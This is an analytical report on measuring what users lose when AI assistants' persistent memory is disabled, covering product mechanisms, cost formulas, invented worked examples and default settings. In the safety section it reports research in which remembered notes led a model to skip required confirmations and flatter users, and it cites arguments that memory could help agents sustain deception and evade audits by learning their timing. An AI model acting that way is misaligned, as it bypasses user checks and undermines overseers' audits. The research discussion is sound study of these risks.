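# Measuring the usefulness cost of disabling persistent memory in AI assistants

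## What persistent memory does and what switching it off removes

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer some form of it. It lets an assistant answer a question about "my camera" without asking which camera, and keep formatting meeting notes the way a user once requested. Some safety researchers see a hazard in this stored information and have proposed AI systems that retain nothing between queries. A developer weighing such a proposal needs to estimate the usefulness cost, which is the value a user gets with memory on minus the value of the best substitute available with memory off. Evidence about it comes from the settings users choose, how long they keep using a product, randomised trials, and side-by-side comparisons of answers.

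### How products add memory to a model that has none

A large language model writes an assistant's replies using its weights and its context window. The weights are numerical parameters set during training, and ordinary conversation does not change them. The context window is the text the application sends to the model with each request. Within a single chat, the model seems to remember earlier messages because the application resends the whole transcript every time (Adobe eLearning, *Why AI Forgets Stateless vs Stateful Architecture*, 2025). A new chat starts with an empty transcript, so nothing from the last one reaches the model.

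Persistent memory is a store outside the model, together with a procedure for putting parts of it back into the context window. The whole store rarely fits. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of personalisation in Gemini, Venkatachary (2026) writes that Gemini 3 has a context window of one million tokens (word fragments) and that a user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Google's system searches those sources for material relevant to the request and puts a selection into the window.

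ChatGPT's first memory feature, introduced in 2024, was saved memories, a list of short facts about the user that ChatGPT writes during conversations and the user can read in the settings. Examples in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) include a user who owns a coffee shop and a toddler who loves jellyfish. Users can also dictate entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from the ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users donated. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that"; ChatGPT wrote the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search can miss requests worded differently, but the gap is wide enough to show that ChatGPT chooses far more of the entries than users do.

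Chat-history reference, which OpenAI added in April 2025, uses past conversations as well as the saved list to shape new answers. A commenter on Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) inferred the mechanism from users' reports that ChatGPT either had a detail from another session or lacked it entirely, and that it drew on only a few sessions at a time. That pattern fits retrieval, in which software finds related passages and inserts them into the context, plus a written summary of the user. Retraining the model on each user's chats would more likely have produced blurred, partial recall.

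OpenAI calls its method "dreaming". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), a background process combines information from many conversations into an up-to-date picture of the user, without the user having to ask it to remember anything. The first version, in 2025, supplemented the saved list. The version OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 is the basis of the whole memory system and revises entries as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went. Users can read and correct a summary of this picture, but the summary omits some of what ChatGPT can use.

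### One request with memory on and with memory off

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a user who asks what to buy to use TTL with "my underwater photography setup". TTL, or through-the-lens metering, lets the camera measure the light and control the flash automatically. Under water, it works only if the camera, waterproof housing and flash units are compatible.

With memory off, the model receives the question but no description of the user's setup, so it gives a general guide. The guide lists the parts a diver would need, compares fibre-optic with electrical connections, and gives the rule that camera, trigger and flash must match. It ends with a note that the exact part numbers depend on equipment the model has no record of. The user still has to work out which products fit.

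With memory on, the system can supply details from earlier chats alongside the same question: the user has a Sony A1 II camera, a Nauticam housing and two models of flash, and often shoots close-ups. The assistant names a trigger for the first flash, with its stock code. It names a converter for the second flash and warns against buying it for the first. It says that probably no single device will run both flashes in TTL mode, and recommends the trigger because the user shoots close-ups.

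OpenAI chose this example, and the question suits the feature because "my setup" means nothing unless the model has been told what the setup is. OpenAI also compares only the answers with and without memory. A diver who knows that memory is off could name the camera, housing and flashes in one sentence, which would give a capable model nearly all the facts that shaped the better answer. OpenAI does not show the answer to that prompt. The difference between the two answers it does show reflects the value of the missing facts, so it is an upper limit on the usefulness lost in this case, and the actual loss could be far smaller.

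Stored information can also make an answer worse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user back home in California asks for takeaway food that is still open and, because of an outdated memory, gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore. Venkatachary describes a similar fault in Gemini, called "tunnel vision", with the example of a user who likes coffee shops, asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Switching memory off removes these errors along with the benefits.

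### What "off" can mean

Memory can be "off" in several ways. The table is based on the controls described in OpenAI's 2026 help page *Memory in ChatGPT* and adds a product that never had memory.

| Form of "off" | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One temporary chat | The chat creates and updates no memories. | Existing memories remain, and the chat can still use them unless the user first selects "Unpersonalized". |
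| No chat-history reference | ChatGPT stops using past conversations. OpenAI schedules what it derived from them for deletion within 30 days. | Saved memories stay in use, and the original chats stay in the user's history. |
| No saved memories | ChatGPT stops using the list. The same switch also turns off chat-history reference. | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT can draw new memories from them if the user turns the feature back on. |
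| Deletion of the store | "Delete and turn off memory" erases the remembered information in the summary and disables the feature. | Past chats remain, as do copies of the information in files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. |
| A product built without memory | The assistant never carries information between chats. | The user keeps whatever records they make, along with old chats if the product stores them. |

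OpenAI said in its 2024 launch post that temporary chats would not use memory, but they now draw on existing memories by default. A researcher who treats every temporary chat as memory-free will mislabel some of the data. The "Unpersonalized" option avoids this problem, but it also drops the user's custom instructions, which are one of the ordinary substitutes for memory.

The consumer switch also restricts memory less than a safety proposal would require. Turning memory off does not disable what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, so some information can still pass between conversations. Project-only memory is a milder restriction than turning memory off. It lets chats within a project refer to one another but not to conversations outside it.

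### What users can do instead

A memory-free alternative is anything a user does to supply context when memory is off. The simplest is to type or paste the facts into the new chat. This works well when the user knows which facts matter and has them at hand, as the diver probably does. It works badly when the user has forgotten a preference they stated months ago, or doesn't realize a detail is relevant until the assistant gives a wrong answer.

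Custom instructions are guidance that the user writes once and the application includes in later chats. They suit stable facts such as a profession, a diet or a preferred format, and they leave the user to choose which facts to include. The 96% figure from Dash and colleagues suggests how much of this choosing users would have to take over, though they would not need to copy every entry, because many may never improve an answer.

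Reopening an old chat restores its full transcript because the application resends it with the next message. This works well for a long project kept in one conversation. It fails when the relevant facts are spread across many chats, and a long enough conversation outgrows the context window. Some users keep a document of background notes and attach it when they need it, which is a manual version of a saved list.

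The effort of working without persistent memory varies by person and task. Someone who asks unrelated factual questions loses almost nothing, while someone who returns each week to the same tax dispute, training plan or manuscript has to restate a good deal of context.

### Why a developer might withhold memory

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) contains the clearest proposal for a system without memory. It describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates how probable an answer is and does not act in the world. Each query would go to a fresh instance because, the paper argues, a persistent internal state could give an AI situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and could conceal misaligned goals. Statelessness is one of several safeguards in the design, which is intended for systems far more capable than a chatbot that remembers details such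 as which camera a user owns.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, describes how memory could help agents, AI systems that take actions as well as write text, to deceive people and evade safety audits. An agent that carries out a deception over weeks has to keep track of what it has done and what it has reported. An agent that recalls past audits could learn their timing and content and use that knowledge to evade later ones. Without memory, sustaining the deception and evading the audits both become much harder.

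These arguments concern future systems, but experiments on current models have found a more mundane danger, which is that models apply remembered instructions to tasks where they don't belong. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models a low-stakes coding task during which the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. Each model wrote itself a note, which the researchers loaded into a fresh session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing a payment configuration. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 66% to 81% of these sessions, depending on the type of task, compared with less than 1% without memory. In a test closer to ordinary chat, the same model preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time when given notes from users who had asked for kindness, up from 21%. The researchers deliberately chose later tasks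 to which the notes should not apply, so the figures show that the failure exists but are little guide to how often it occurs in normal use.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety risks grow as an agent accumulates memories. They ran a fixed set of requests against snapshots of an agent's memory, taken after progressively longer runs of routine work, and compared the results with those of the same agent without memory. Agents with memory committed more safety violations, such as passing one patient's details to another, and the rate rose with the length of the history. The highest rates come from requests the researchers selected because they had already caused trouble, so they don't show how common such violations are in ordinary use.

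A developer has to weigh these gains against the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time given up to make an AI system safer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from development expense and delay before release. Withholding memory mainly affects performance. Leike measures that loss as the percentage of extra computation a safer model needs to match the original performance, so a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. For missing memory, a natural counterpart is the extra work a user must do to get an equally good answer. In the camera example, that might mean typing a single sentence, but a user who has forgotten the relevant fact can't supply it.

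Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can move to a rival without it. Herd compares a model that cannot learn on the job to an office worker with profound amnesia, who can follow written instructions but needs everything explained again each day. He concludes that memory is close to certain to arrive because of its economic advantage, though he shares the safety concern, since he expects new beliefs to change how an AI system applies its values. In *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, a report of his interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Kantrowitz calls memory the company's real "moat", because users who have invested their history in one assistant would find it hard to leave. This gives companies another reason to offer memory, even if it improves answers very little. The commenter who analysed ChatGPT's memory in 2025 had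 noticed no clear, large benefit from it.

DeChant objects to a ban because an agent's memories give its overseers a record they can use to monitor and explain what it did. He therefore recommends memory that users can read, delete and detach, and that the agent cannot edit.

Which of these positions is practical depends on the size of the usefulness cost. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two general responses to such a tax, which are getting developers to accept it and reducing it. One developer could withhold memory and keep most of its customers if the cost is small, but a large cost would probably call for a rule that also binds competitors, or for better memory-free alternatives that reduce it.

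Better alternatives to persistent memory, however, may bring back part of the risk. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, supplying the raw transcript of an earlier session, without any note, still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for the two models they tested most closely. A user who pastes an old conversation into a new chat gives the model the same kind of text.

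## Defining the usefulness cost of a missing memory

To put the usefulness cost in a formula, take one user and a stated period, such as a week. Let Y(1) be how well the week's work with the assistant turns out when memory is on, and let Y(0) be how well the same week turns out for the same user with the best memory-free alternative. The usefulness cost for that user is the expected difference:

C = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

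E is the average over the tasks a user might have during the week, since a user who asks only about the weather loses nothing. A positive C means the user is worse off with memory off. C needs a stated period because it can change as the memory store fills up and the user gets used to the feature.

Y also needs a unit. Minutes of the user's time are the easiest to reason about, and the examples below use them. Satisfaction ratings capture things that minutes don't, such as annoyance, but one person's 5 may be another's 6. Money is a third option. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, had 1,999 American users of AI assistants choose between hypothetical subscription plans, and inferred from their choices what each feature was worth to them. Keeping human reviewers out of their conversations was worth $11.20 a month. The study did not include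 memory as a feature, but the same method could price it.

### Why nobody observes both outcomes

A user spends a given week either with memory or without it, so only one of the two outcomes happens. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models*, a 2024 paper on research methods, credits the statistician Paul Holland with naming this "the fundamental problem of causal inference". The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes an imaginary solution in which one identical twin gets the treatment, the other doesn't, and nothing else could make their outcomes differ. Real studies can only estimate an average. If researchers assign memory at random, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average of C. Comparing one user's week with memory to a later week without it gives weaker evidence, because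 the tasks change and the user learns.

A researcher can send the same request to the same model with and without memory, but this compares only two answers, while C covers a two-week period. The user's next message depends on the answer they got. The request sent without memory also usually lacks background that the user could have added, as in OpenAI's camera example.

In the definition, Y(0) is the outcome with whichever substitute works best for that user, but some users will need more than a few days to find that substitute. A study that switches memory off therefore measures the loss under whatever workarounds people are using at the time. That loss is at least as large as C and probably larger at the start.

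How a study turns memory off also affects its result. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work* distinguishes pausing memory from resetting it. Claude adds nothing to memory from conversations held during a pause, whereas a reset permanently deletes everything stored. A month without memory therefore reduces usefulness more after a reset, because the user comes back to an empty store. OpenAI lists custom instructions and files among the sources that ChatGPT's memory can draw on, so an experiment that removed every source would also remove the substitutes for memory.

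### The parts of the cost

For a user who has n sessions (separate conversations) in a week, the cost breaks down as follows:

C = n × [p × a × (G + T) − q × H]

Here p is the share of sessions in which information from an earlier conversation is relevant, and a is the share of those in which an assistant with memory finds the information and uses it well. T is the time that a user without memory spends on re-provision, which means restating something they already told the assistant. G is how much memory still improves the answer after the user has restated what they can. The share of sessions in which memory makes things worse is q, and the average damage is H. G and H have to be converted into minutes, for instance by counting the time it takes to correct a bad answer.

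Memory may rarely be relevant to a session. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) found verified memory moments in only about 3.5% of sessions with a diary chatbot. A memory moment is a point at which someone asks for, uses or restates information from an earlier conversation. They searched for explicit cues such as "as I mentioned before", so they did not count cases where a user silently puts up with a generic answer.

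The factor a accounts for cases where the assistant has the right information but doesn't use it. In those cases, the user has to restate the facts whether memory is on or off, so the session adds nothing to C.

G and T trade off against each other. The diver from OpenAI's camera example can name the equipment in one sentence, so T is a few seconds and G is close to zero. Someone who has forgotten the relevant fact can't restate it, so T is zero and G is the whole difference between a good answer and a poor one. Adding the full restating time to the full difference in quality would count the same loss twice, since restating closes the gap. A user who picks the best alternative restates only when doing so is a smaller loss than accepting the poorer answer, so G + T cannot exceed the gap between the answer with memory and the answer to the bare request.

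Measuring re-provision in seconds may understate its burden on users. In sessions where users returned to earlier topics, Sumida and colleagues found that longer user messages were associated with lower satisfaction, which they attribute to the burden of repeating oneself. This is a correlation, and people may also write longer messages when they are having a bad day.

The cost of missing memory should include only the effort beyond what the user would have made anyway, averaged over all sessions, including the many in which memory is irrelevant. This average is easy to get wrong. In his essay on alignment taxes, Leike considers a model that must produce four answers and keep the best one on 10% of tasks, and he puts the tax at 40%. A reader corrected the figure to 30% in a comment under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong post about the essay. The model does four units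 of work on a tenth of the tasks and one unit on the rest, which averages 1.3 units per task, compared with the one unit it would have done anyway.

### How the total can be negative

The list of Singapore restaurants in OpenAI's example came from an outdated memory, and *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for such faults. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for two others: cross-domain leakage, where details from one part of a user's life appear in an unrelated answer, and memory-induced sycophancy, where the assistant uses what it knows about the user to flatter or agree with them. A memory can also be intrusive even when it is accurate and current.

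When q × H is larger than p × a × (G + T), C is negative and the user would be better off without memory. Alignment taxes can also be negative. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that alignment training sometimes raises a model's benchmark scores, which makes the performance tax negative.

Some evidence suggests that the two sides are close for ordinary requests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with their memories and one without. When the model's instructions were to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%. When the instructions were to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. These figures don't estimate C, because the researchers left out queries that depended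 on earlier conversations, where memory can help most, and picked the pairs in which memory had changed the answer most. They do show that G can be negative on average for requests that make sense on their own.

The sign of C can also differ between kinds of memory for the same person. In *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks to keep saved memories on and chat-history reference off, because details from past chats were carrying over from one project into another. Project-only memory prevents this but ignores saved memories, and copying the same facts into every project "doubles the workload". For this user, C is positive for saved memories and negative for chat-history reference, so a single switch for both would mean either accepting the carryover or losing saved memories.

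### A casual user and a project user

All the numbers in this example are invented. A casual user has 20 sessions a week, memory matters in 5% of them, and restating the context takes 40 seconds. The assistant always uses memory well when it matters, so a is 1, and restating brings the answer fully up to standard, so G is 0. Without memory, the user has to restate the context in one session a week and loses 40 seconds a week.

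A project user who is writing a long report also has 20 sessions a week and needs 40 seconds to restate the context, but memory matters in 60% of the sessions. This user restates the context 12 times a week and loses 480 seconds, which is 12 times the casual user's loss.

Memory can also do harm. Suppose that casual and project users each spend two minutes noticing and correcting a wrong or stale memory in one session out of 40. At 20 sessions a week, that averages 60 seconds a week per user. Suppose also that there are nine casual users for every project user.

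| Per week | Casual user | Project user | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which memory matters | 1 | 12 | 2.1 |
| Restating time that memory saves | 40 s | 480 s | 84 s |
| Time lost to memory errors | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Usefulness cost, C | −20 s | 420 s | 24 s |

Without memory, users would lose an average of 24 seconds a week, little more than a second per session. But nine in ten users would save time, while one in ten would lose seven minutes every week. A company that looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that memory helps everyone a little and that nobody would much mind losing it.

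The project user may have a faster alternative to typing. Suppose a document of background notes takes three minutes a week to keep up to date and five seconds to attach. Twelve attachments and the upkeep take 240 seconds, half the time needed to restate everything by hand. The document would waste the casual user's time, since they would spend 185 seconds to avoid a loss of 40. With the document, the project user's C falls from 420 to 180 seconds and the average over all users falls to zero, although no user in the example has a C of zero.

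An average also depends on the mix of users, so a figure from one product may not apply to another. If project users made up half of the original population, the average would be 200 seconds, even if neither kind of user changed.

### Four quantities that are easily confused

The average over all users, 24 seconds in the table, is how much time people would lose on average if memory were off for everyone instead of on for everyone. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect.

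The effect on those who use memory is a separate quantity, which *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) lists as the effect in the treated group. If every casual user notices the errors and switches memory off, only project users still use it, and the effect on them is 420 seconds. If the company then disabled memory for everybody, nine users in ten would lose nothing because theirs was already off, and the average loss across all users would be 42 seconds. The same population can therefore give an average of 24, 42 or 420 seconds, depending on which users are counted and what they had chosen beforehand. "Use" also needs a definition, because many people leave memory on but rarely have a session in which it matters.

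Developers often want to know the marginal value of better memory over basic memory, because they are usually deciding whether to improve an existing feature. That value can be tiny even when C is large. If a short list of saved facts spares a user 35 of the 40 seconds of restating, and a full search of past chats spares the other 5, a trial comparing the two kinds of memory will show a benefit of 5 seconds, although disabling memory altogether would add 40 seconds. In Sumida and colleagues' deployment, all seven versions of the chatbot had at least a summary of earlier conversations, and more elaborate memory did not raise satisfaction. They say this result concerns what extra capacity adds to a summary and does not settle the value of memory in general.

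The last of the four is the developer's loss of customers, measured in people or revenue. It can't be calculated from an average of C, because each customer either stays or leaves. A user leaves when C is larger than the burden of moving to another assistant, which includes setting it up and losing anything the user liked about the old one. Suppose that burden is equivalent to losing two minutes a week. The project users would leave, and the developer would lose a tenth of its customers, quite possibly the tenth most willing to pay. The average C in the table would not reveal this loss, because it is only 24 seconds and no user actually has that C.

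### One firm or all firms

That calculation assumes that rivals still offer memory. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, defines a system's performance-competitiveness relative to competing systems, so a product can become less competitive without getting any worse. If every firm disabled memory at once, the project user would have no better assistant to switch to, and no firm would lose customers to another over memory. But *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that a less capable model is worth less to customers even without competition, so some would still pay less, use the assistant less or give it up.

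When only one firm disables memory, the project user moves to a rival and loses two minutes a week from the move, rather than the seven they would lose if every firm disabled it. An industry-wide ban is therefore easier on firms than acting alone, but harder on the people who rely on memory most. A lone firm's decision may also achieve less for safety, since the users with the most stored information are the most likely to take it to a company that keeps memory on.

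If only one firm disabled memory, the number of customers it lost would depend on how hard it is to switch assistants, and there are signs that switching is getting easier. Four in five users in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. (The paper is a preprint, and Zou works at a company, Profound.) Users who already split their tasks this way could move only their memory-dependent projects to another assistant, so the firm would lose that work but keep their accounts.

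Memory itself gives users a reason to stay with a provider, the "moat" that Kantrowitz described. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, without data, that a right to move one's history to another provider would weaken this effect. Rivals have already begun to make the move easy. On 2 March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026), Anthropic released a tool that carries memories from other assistants into Claude, including for users who don't pay. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that this takes less than a minute. The user pastes a prepared prompt into the old assistant to get a list of what it remembers, then pastes the list into Claude. If the old provider had already deleted the user's memories, the prompt would retrieve little. Google's *Make the switch* (2026),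 an announcement for users in the Arab world, says Gemini also accepts a file of the user's complete chat history, which avoids this problem.

An experiment inside one company cannot measure the effect of an industry-wide ban, because each user's outcome depends on what other firms do. The usual methods assume that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment, and *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* notes that this assumption fails when the outcome also depends on what others receive. If a company switched memory off for a random tenth of its users, some would take their projects to a rival. From the departures, the company could estimate what acting alone would cost, but not how much those users would have lost with no rival to go to.

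*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses this kind of situation as a collective action problem, in which each company might prefer that all of them act safely but fears being the only one to do so. Two of the conditions it identifies for cooperation apply here: a company should lose little if it cooperates and others don't, and should gain little by defecting when others cooperate. Easy imports work against both, because they let a firm that keeps memory on take project users from every firm that turns it off. A rule requiring all firms to turn memory off would remove the fear of acting alone, but it would also leave project users with no assistant with memory to switch to.

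## What opt-in and opt-out rates reveal

Where memory is on by default, the opt-out rate is the share of users who switch it off. Where memory is off by default, the opt-in rate is the share who switch it on. A company can easily calculate either rate because it can check at any time which users have memory on. Both rates count choices that users actually made, but they are easy to misread because a user who leaves a setting alone may like it, dislike it or not know it exists.

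### Which assistants had memory on by default

Company pages are the best guide to defaults, because press accounts of ChatGPT disagree. When OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations in April 2025, VentureBeat described the change as a default, while MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* called saved memories "opt-in". OpenAI does not state the default outright in its launch post, but it tells users how to turn memory off and says ChatGPT won't use the past conversations of people who have "already opted out". Because users would only need to opt out if memory were on by default, the table below lists it as on.

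Claude's memory default has moved from off to on. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* described memory as "fully optional" and told users to enable it in their settings. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users, but people on workplace plans still had to turn it on themselves. Members of most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026 start with memory on, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude's search of past chats is also on by default on paid plans. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported that at launch this search ran only when a user asked for it. Leaving it on therefore committed the user to very little.

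Google chose different defaults for different kinds of data. Gemini uses past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* and a later announcement for Canada, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, stays off until the user connects those apps (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Google has not offered it in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, according to its product page, *Personal Intelligence*.

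The dates for Claude in the table come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. Some details about plans and regions come from 9to5Google (2025), Tech.co's *How to Turn On (and Off) ChatGPT’s Newly Available Memory Feature* and Android Central's *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers*. A dash means the source gives no information.

| Date | Feature | Plans | Region | Default | Source |
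|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Feb 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories, test | A small portion of Free and Plus users | – | On | OpenAI |
| Between Feb and Sep 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories | All Plus users | Not Europe or Korea | On | Tech.co, OpenAI |
| 5 Sep 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories | Free, Plus, Team, Enterprise | – | On | OpenAI |
| Late 2024 | Gemini: Saved Info | – | – | Stores what users ask it to | Android Central |
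| 10 Apr 2025 | ChatGPT: chat-history reference | Plus, Pro | Not the EU, UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein | On, unless the user had already opted out of memory | OpenAI, MacRumors |
| 3 Jun 2025 | ChatGPT: lighter chat-history reference | Free | – | On | OpenAI |
| 13 Aug 2025 | Gemini: past chats | Free and paid, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected countries; EEA, UK and Switzerland to follow | On | Google, 9to5Google |
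| 11 Sep 2025 | Claude: memory | Team | – | Off | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| 18 Sep 2025 | Claude: memory | Enterprise | – | Off | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| 23 Oct 2025 | Claude: memory | Max, then Pro | – | Off | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| 14 Jan 2026 | Gemini: Personal Intelligence | AI Pro, AI Ultra | United States | Off | Woodward |
| 2026 | Gemini: past chats | All users | Canada | On | Google |
| 2 Mar 2026 | Claude: memory | Free | – | – | Anthropic |
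| 2026 | ChatGPT: improved memory | Healthcare and regulated Enterprise workspaces | – | Off | OpenAI |
| 25 Aug 2026 | Claude: memory across chat and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks | Free, Pro, Max | – | On | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| Later in 2026 | Gemini: Personal Intelligence | Adults with personal accounts | Worldwide except the EEA, Switzerland, UK and Nigeria | Off | Google |
| From 31 Oct 2026 | Claude: memory | Most new Team and Enterprise organisations | – | On | Anthropic |

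Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to leave memory off by default where the information is sensitive or the customer is heavily regulated. Google asks before Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature reads a user's email. Anthropic keeps topics such as health and religion out of Claude's memory unless the user allows them. OpenAI disables its improved memory by default in healthcare workspaces. So if few people opted in to Personal Intelligence and few opted out of Gemini's past-chats setting, the difference in use would reflect how people feel about Gemini reading their email as well as the effect of the default.

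Several of these features launched later in Europe than elsewhere. The delays could serve as a natural experiment on engagement, but they also mean that early opt-out rates would leave out many people who live under strict data-protection law.

### What donated chat histories show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published opt-in or opt-out rates for memory. OpenAI began testing memory in 2024 "to learn how useful it is". That September, OpenAI said it had added a notice when memories change because of feedback from the test, but it did not give the share of testers who kept the feature on. Woodward says Personal Intelligence answers "a top user request", but does not say how many people asked for it or have turned it on.

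The nearest substitute for opt-in and opt-out rates is data from chat histories that users donated to researchers. Dash and colleagues found at least one saved memory in the histories of 65 of their 80 participants (81%). Twenty-five (31%) had explicitly asked ChatGPT to change its memory at least once.

The 81% is not an opt-in rate, because ChatGPT wrote nearly all the entries unprompted. The other 15 participants may not have opted out, since their chats may have contained nothing ChatGPT found worth saving. More than 60% of the participants were from Europe, so some of the 15 may have done much of their chatting before memory was available in their country. The figure also doesn't show who had memory on when they donated, because old entries remain in a user's history after they switch memory off.

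The sample was also unusual. Dash and colleagues recruited regular ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, which gave ChatGPT many chances to save memories. Participants also had to be willing to share their chats with researchers. People with strong privacy concerns, who are probably the most likely to opt out, are also the least likely to volunteer for such a study.

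The 25 people who made a request come closer to showing active demand. They made 84 requests, an average of three to four each, though a few may have been requests to forget something. But because automatic saving removes most of the need to ask, many people who want memory will never have made a request.

Zaman and Hoque (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They analysed the chat histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 7,051 memory events from 766 of them. Of these events, 95% were automatic. They suggest that some of the remaining 291 users may have disabled memory. If all of them had, the opt-out rate would be 28%.

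Light use is a better explanation than opting out for many of the users without saved memories. Zaman and Hoque started with 1,252 donors, dropped the 195 who had sent ten messages or fewer, and counted 766 people with memories among the rest. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, also counted 766, apparently in the same pool before those 195 were removed. If the two pools are the same, none of the 195 had a saved memory. It is much more likely that they had sent too few messages to give ChatGPT anything to save than that all of them had found the setting and switched it off.

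Among all 1,252 donors, 61% had a memory. The share was 72% among donors who had sent more than ten messages, and 81% among the regular users whom Dash and colleagues recruited. The last group lived in different countries, but the pattern suggests that the share depends on how much people use ChatGPT, regardless of what they think of memory.

Users also asked for fewer than one in 20 of the entries in each study. Zaman and Hoque found an explicit command before 4.6% of the memory events, close to the 4% in the smaller study. Garimella had a language model label 12,112 separate entries and found signs of a request in 0.6%. The methods differ, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass.

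### How the same preferences produce different rates

An invented example shows how much the default matters. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 600 prefer memory on, 100 prefer it off and 300 have no preference. Suppose also that only half of the people with a preference know about the setting and would bother to change it.

| | Memory off by default | Memory on by default |
|---|---|---|
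| Users who change the setting | 300 turn memory on | 50 turn memory off |
| Rate | 30% opt-in | 5% opt-out |
| Users who end up with memory on | 300 | 950 |

Sixty percent of users want memory, 10% don't, and the rest have no preference. Either rate alone could mislead, because a reader might infer from the 5% opt-out rate that 95% want memory, or from the 30% opt-in rate that 70% don't.

In this example, 650 people would keep whichever setting is the default. They are the 300 with no preference, the 300 who want memory but wouldn't turn it on, and the 50 who don't want it but wouldn't turn it off.

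Different preferences can also produce the same rate. Among 1,000 users, an opt-out rate of 5% could come from 50 people who dislike memory and all switch it off, or from 500 who dislike it, one in ten of whom do so. A company could tell these cases apart by asking new users to choose "on", "off" or "no preference" before their first chat. If everyone answered honestly, the company would recover the figures of 600, 100 and 300.

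Even those figures would not show how much each person gains or loses. In the earlier example of casual and project users, nine users in ten lost a net 20 seconds a week because of memory. If finding and changing the setting takes two minutes, a casual user who switches memory off needs six weeks to recover that time. Many wouldn't bother, so the opt-out rate could be close to zero even though memory wastes most users' time.

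If memory were off by default, only the project users would have a reason to turn it on. The opt-in rate would be at most 10%, which a company might see as failure even if everyone who benefits had opted in.

### Measuring the pull of the default

Anthropic's rule for workplace accounts makes it possible to measure how strongly the default affects users. In most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, memory starts on for each member, while in older ones it stays off until the member turns it on. The rule uses the date the organisation was first created, so upgrading to a new plan does not move an existing customer into the newer group. Anthropic could compare members who join similar organisations created shortly before and shortly after the cutoff. If 30% of the first group and 95% of the second had memory on three months after joining, most of the gap would probably come from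 the default.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Memory stays off for users who previously turned it off with the same account, even in a new organisation, and for users whose organisation's owner has disabled it for everyone. Anthropic would have to exclude both groups. Companies that set up their accounts in November may also differ from those that did so in October, although the difference should be small if the dates are close.

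A company could avoid that last problem by assigning new accounts one default or the other at random. It could also then estimate how much memory helps the people whose setting depends on the default. Suppose that in the invented example, the group with memory on by default saves an average of 13 more seconds a week than the other group. If the default affects people's time only by changing whether memory is on, the whole difference comes from the 65% of users whose setting depends on the default. Their average gain is therefore 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20 seconds a week.

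The 20-second figure would not apply to the 30% of users who turn memory on whatever the default is. These users probably include many of the people who would lose most from a ban, such as the project users. An experiment with defaults would therefore probably understate the loss of usefulness from removing memory for everyone.

### What users know about memory

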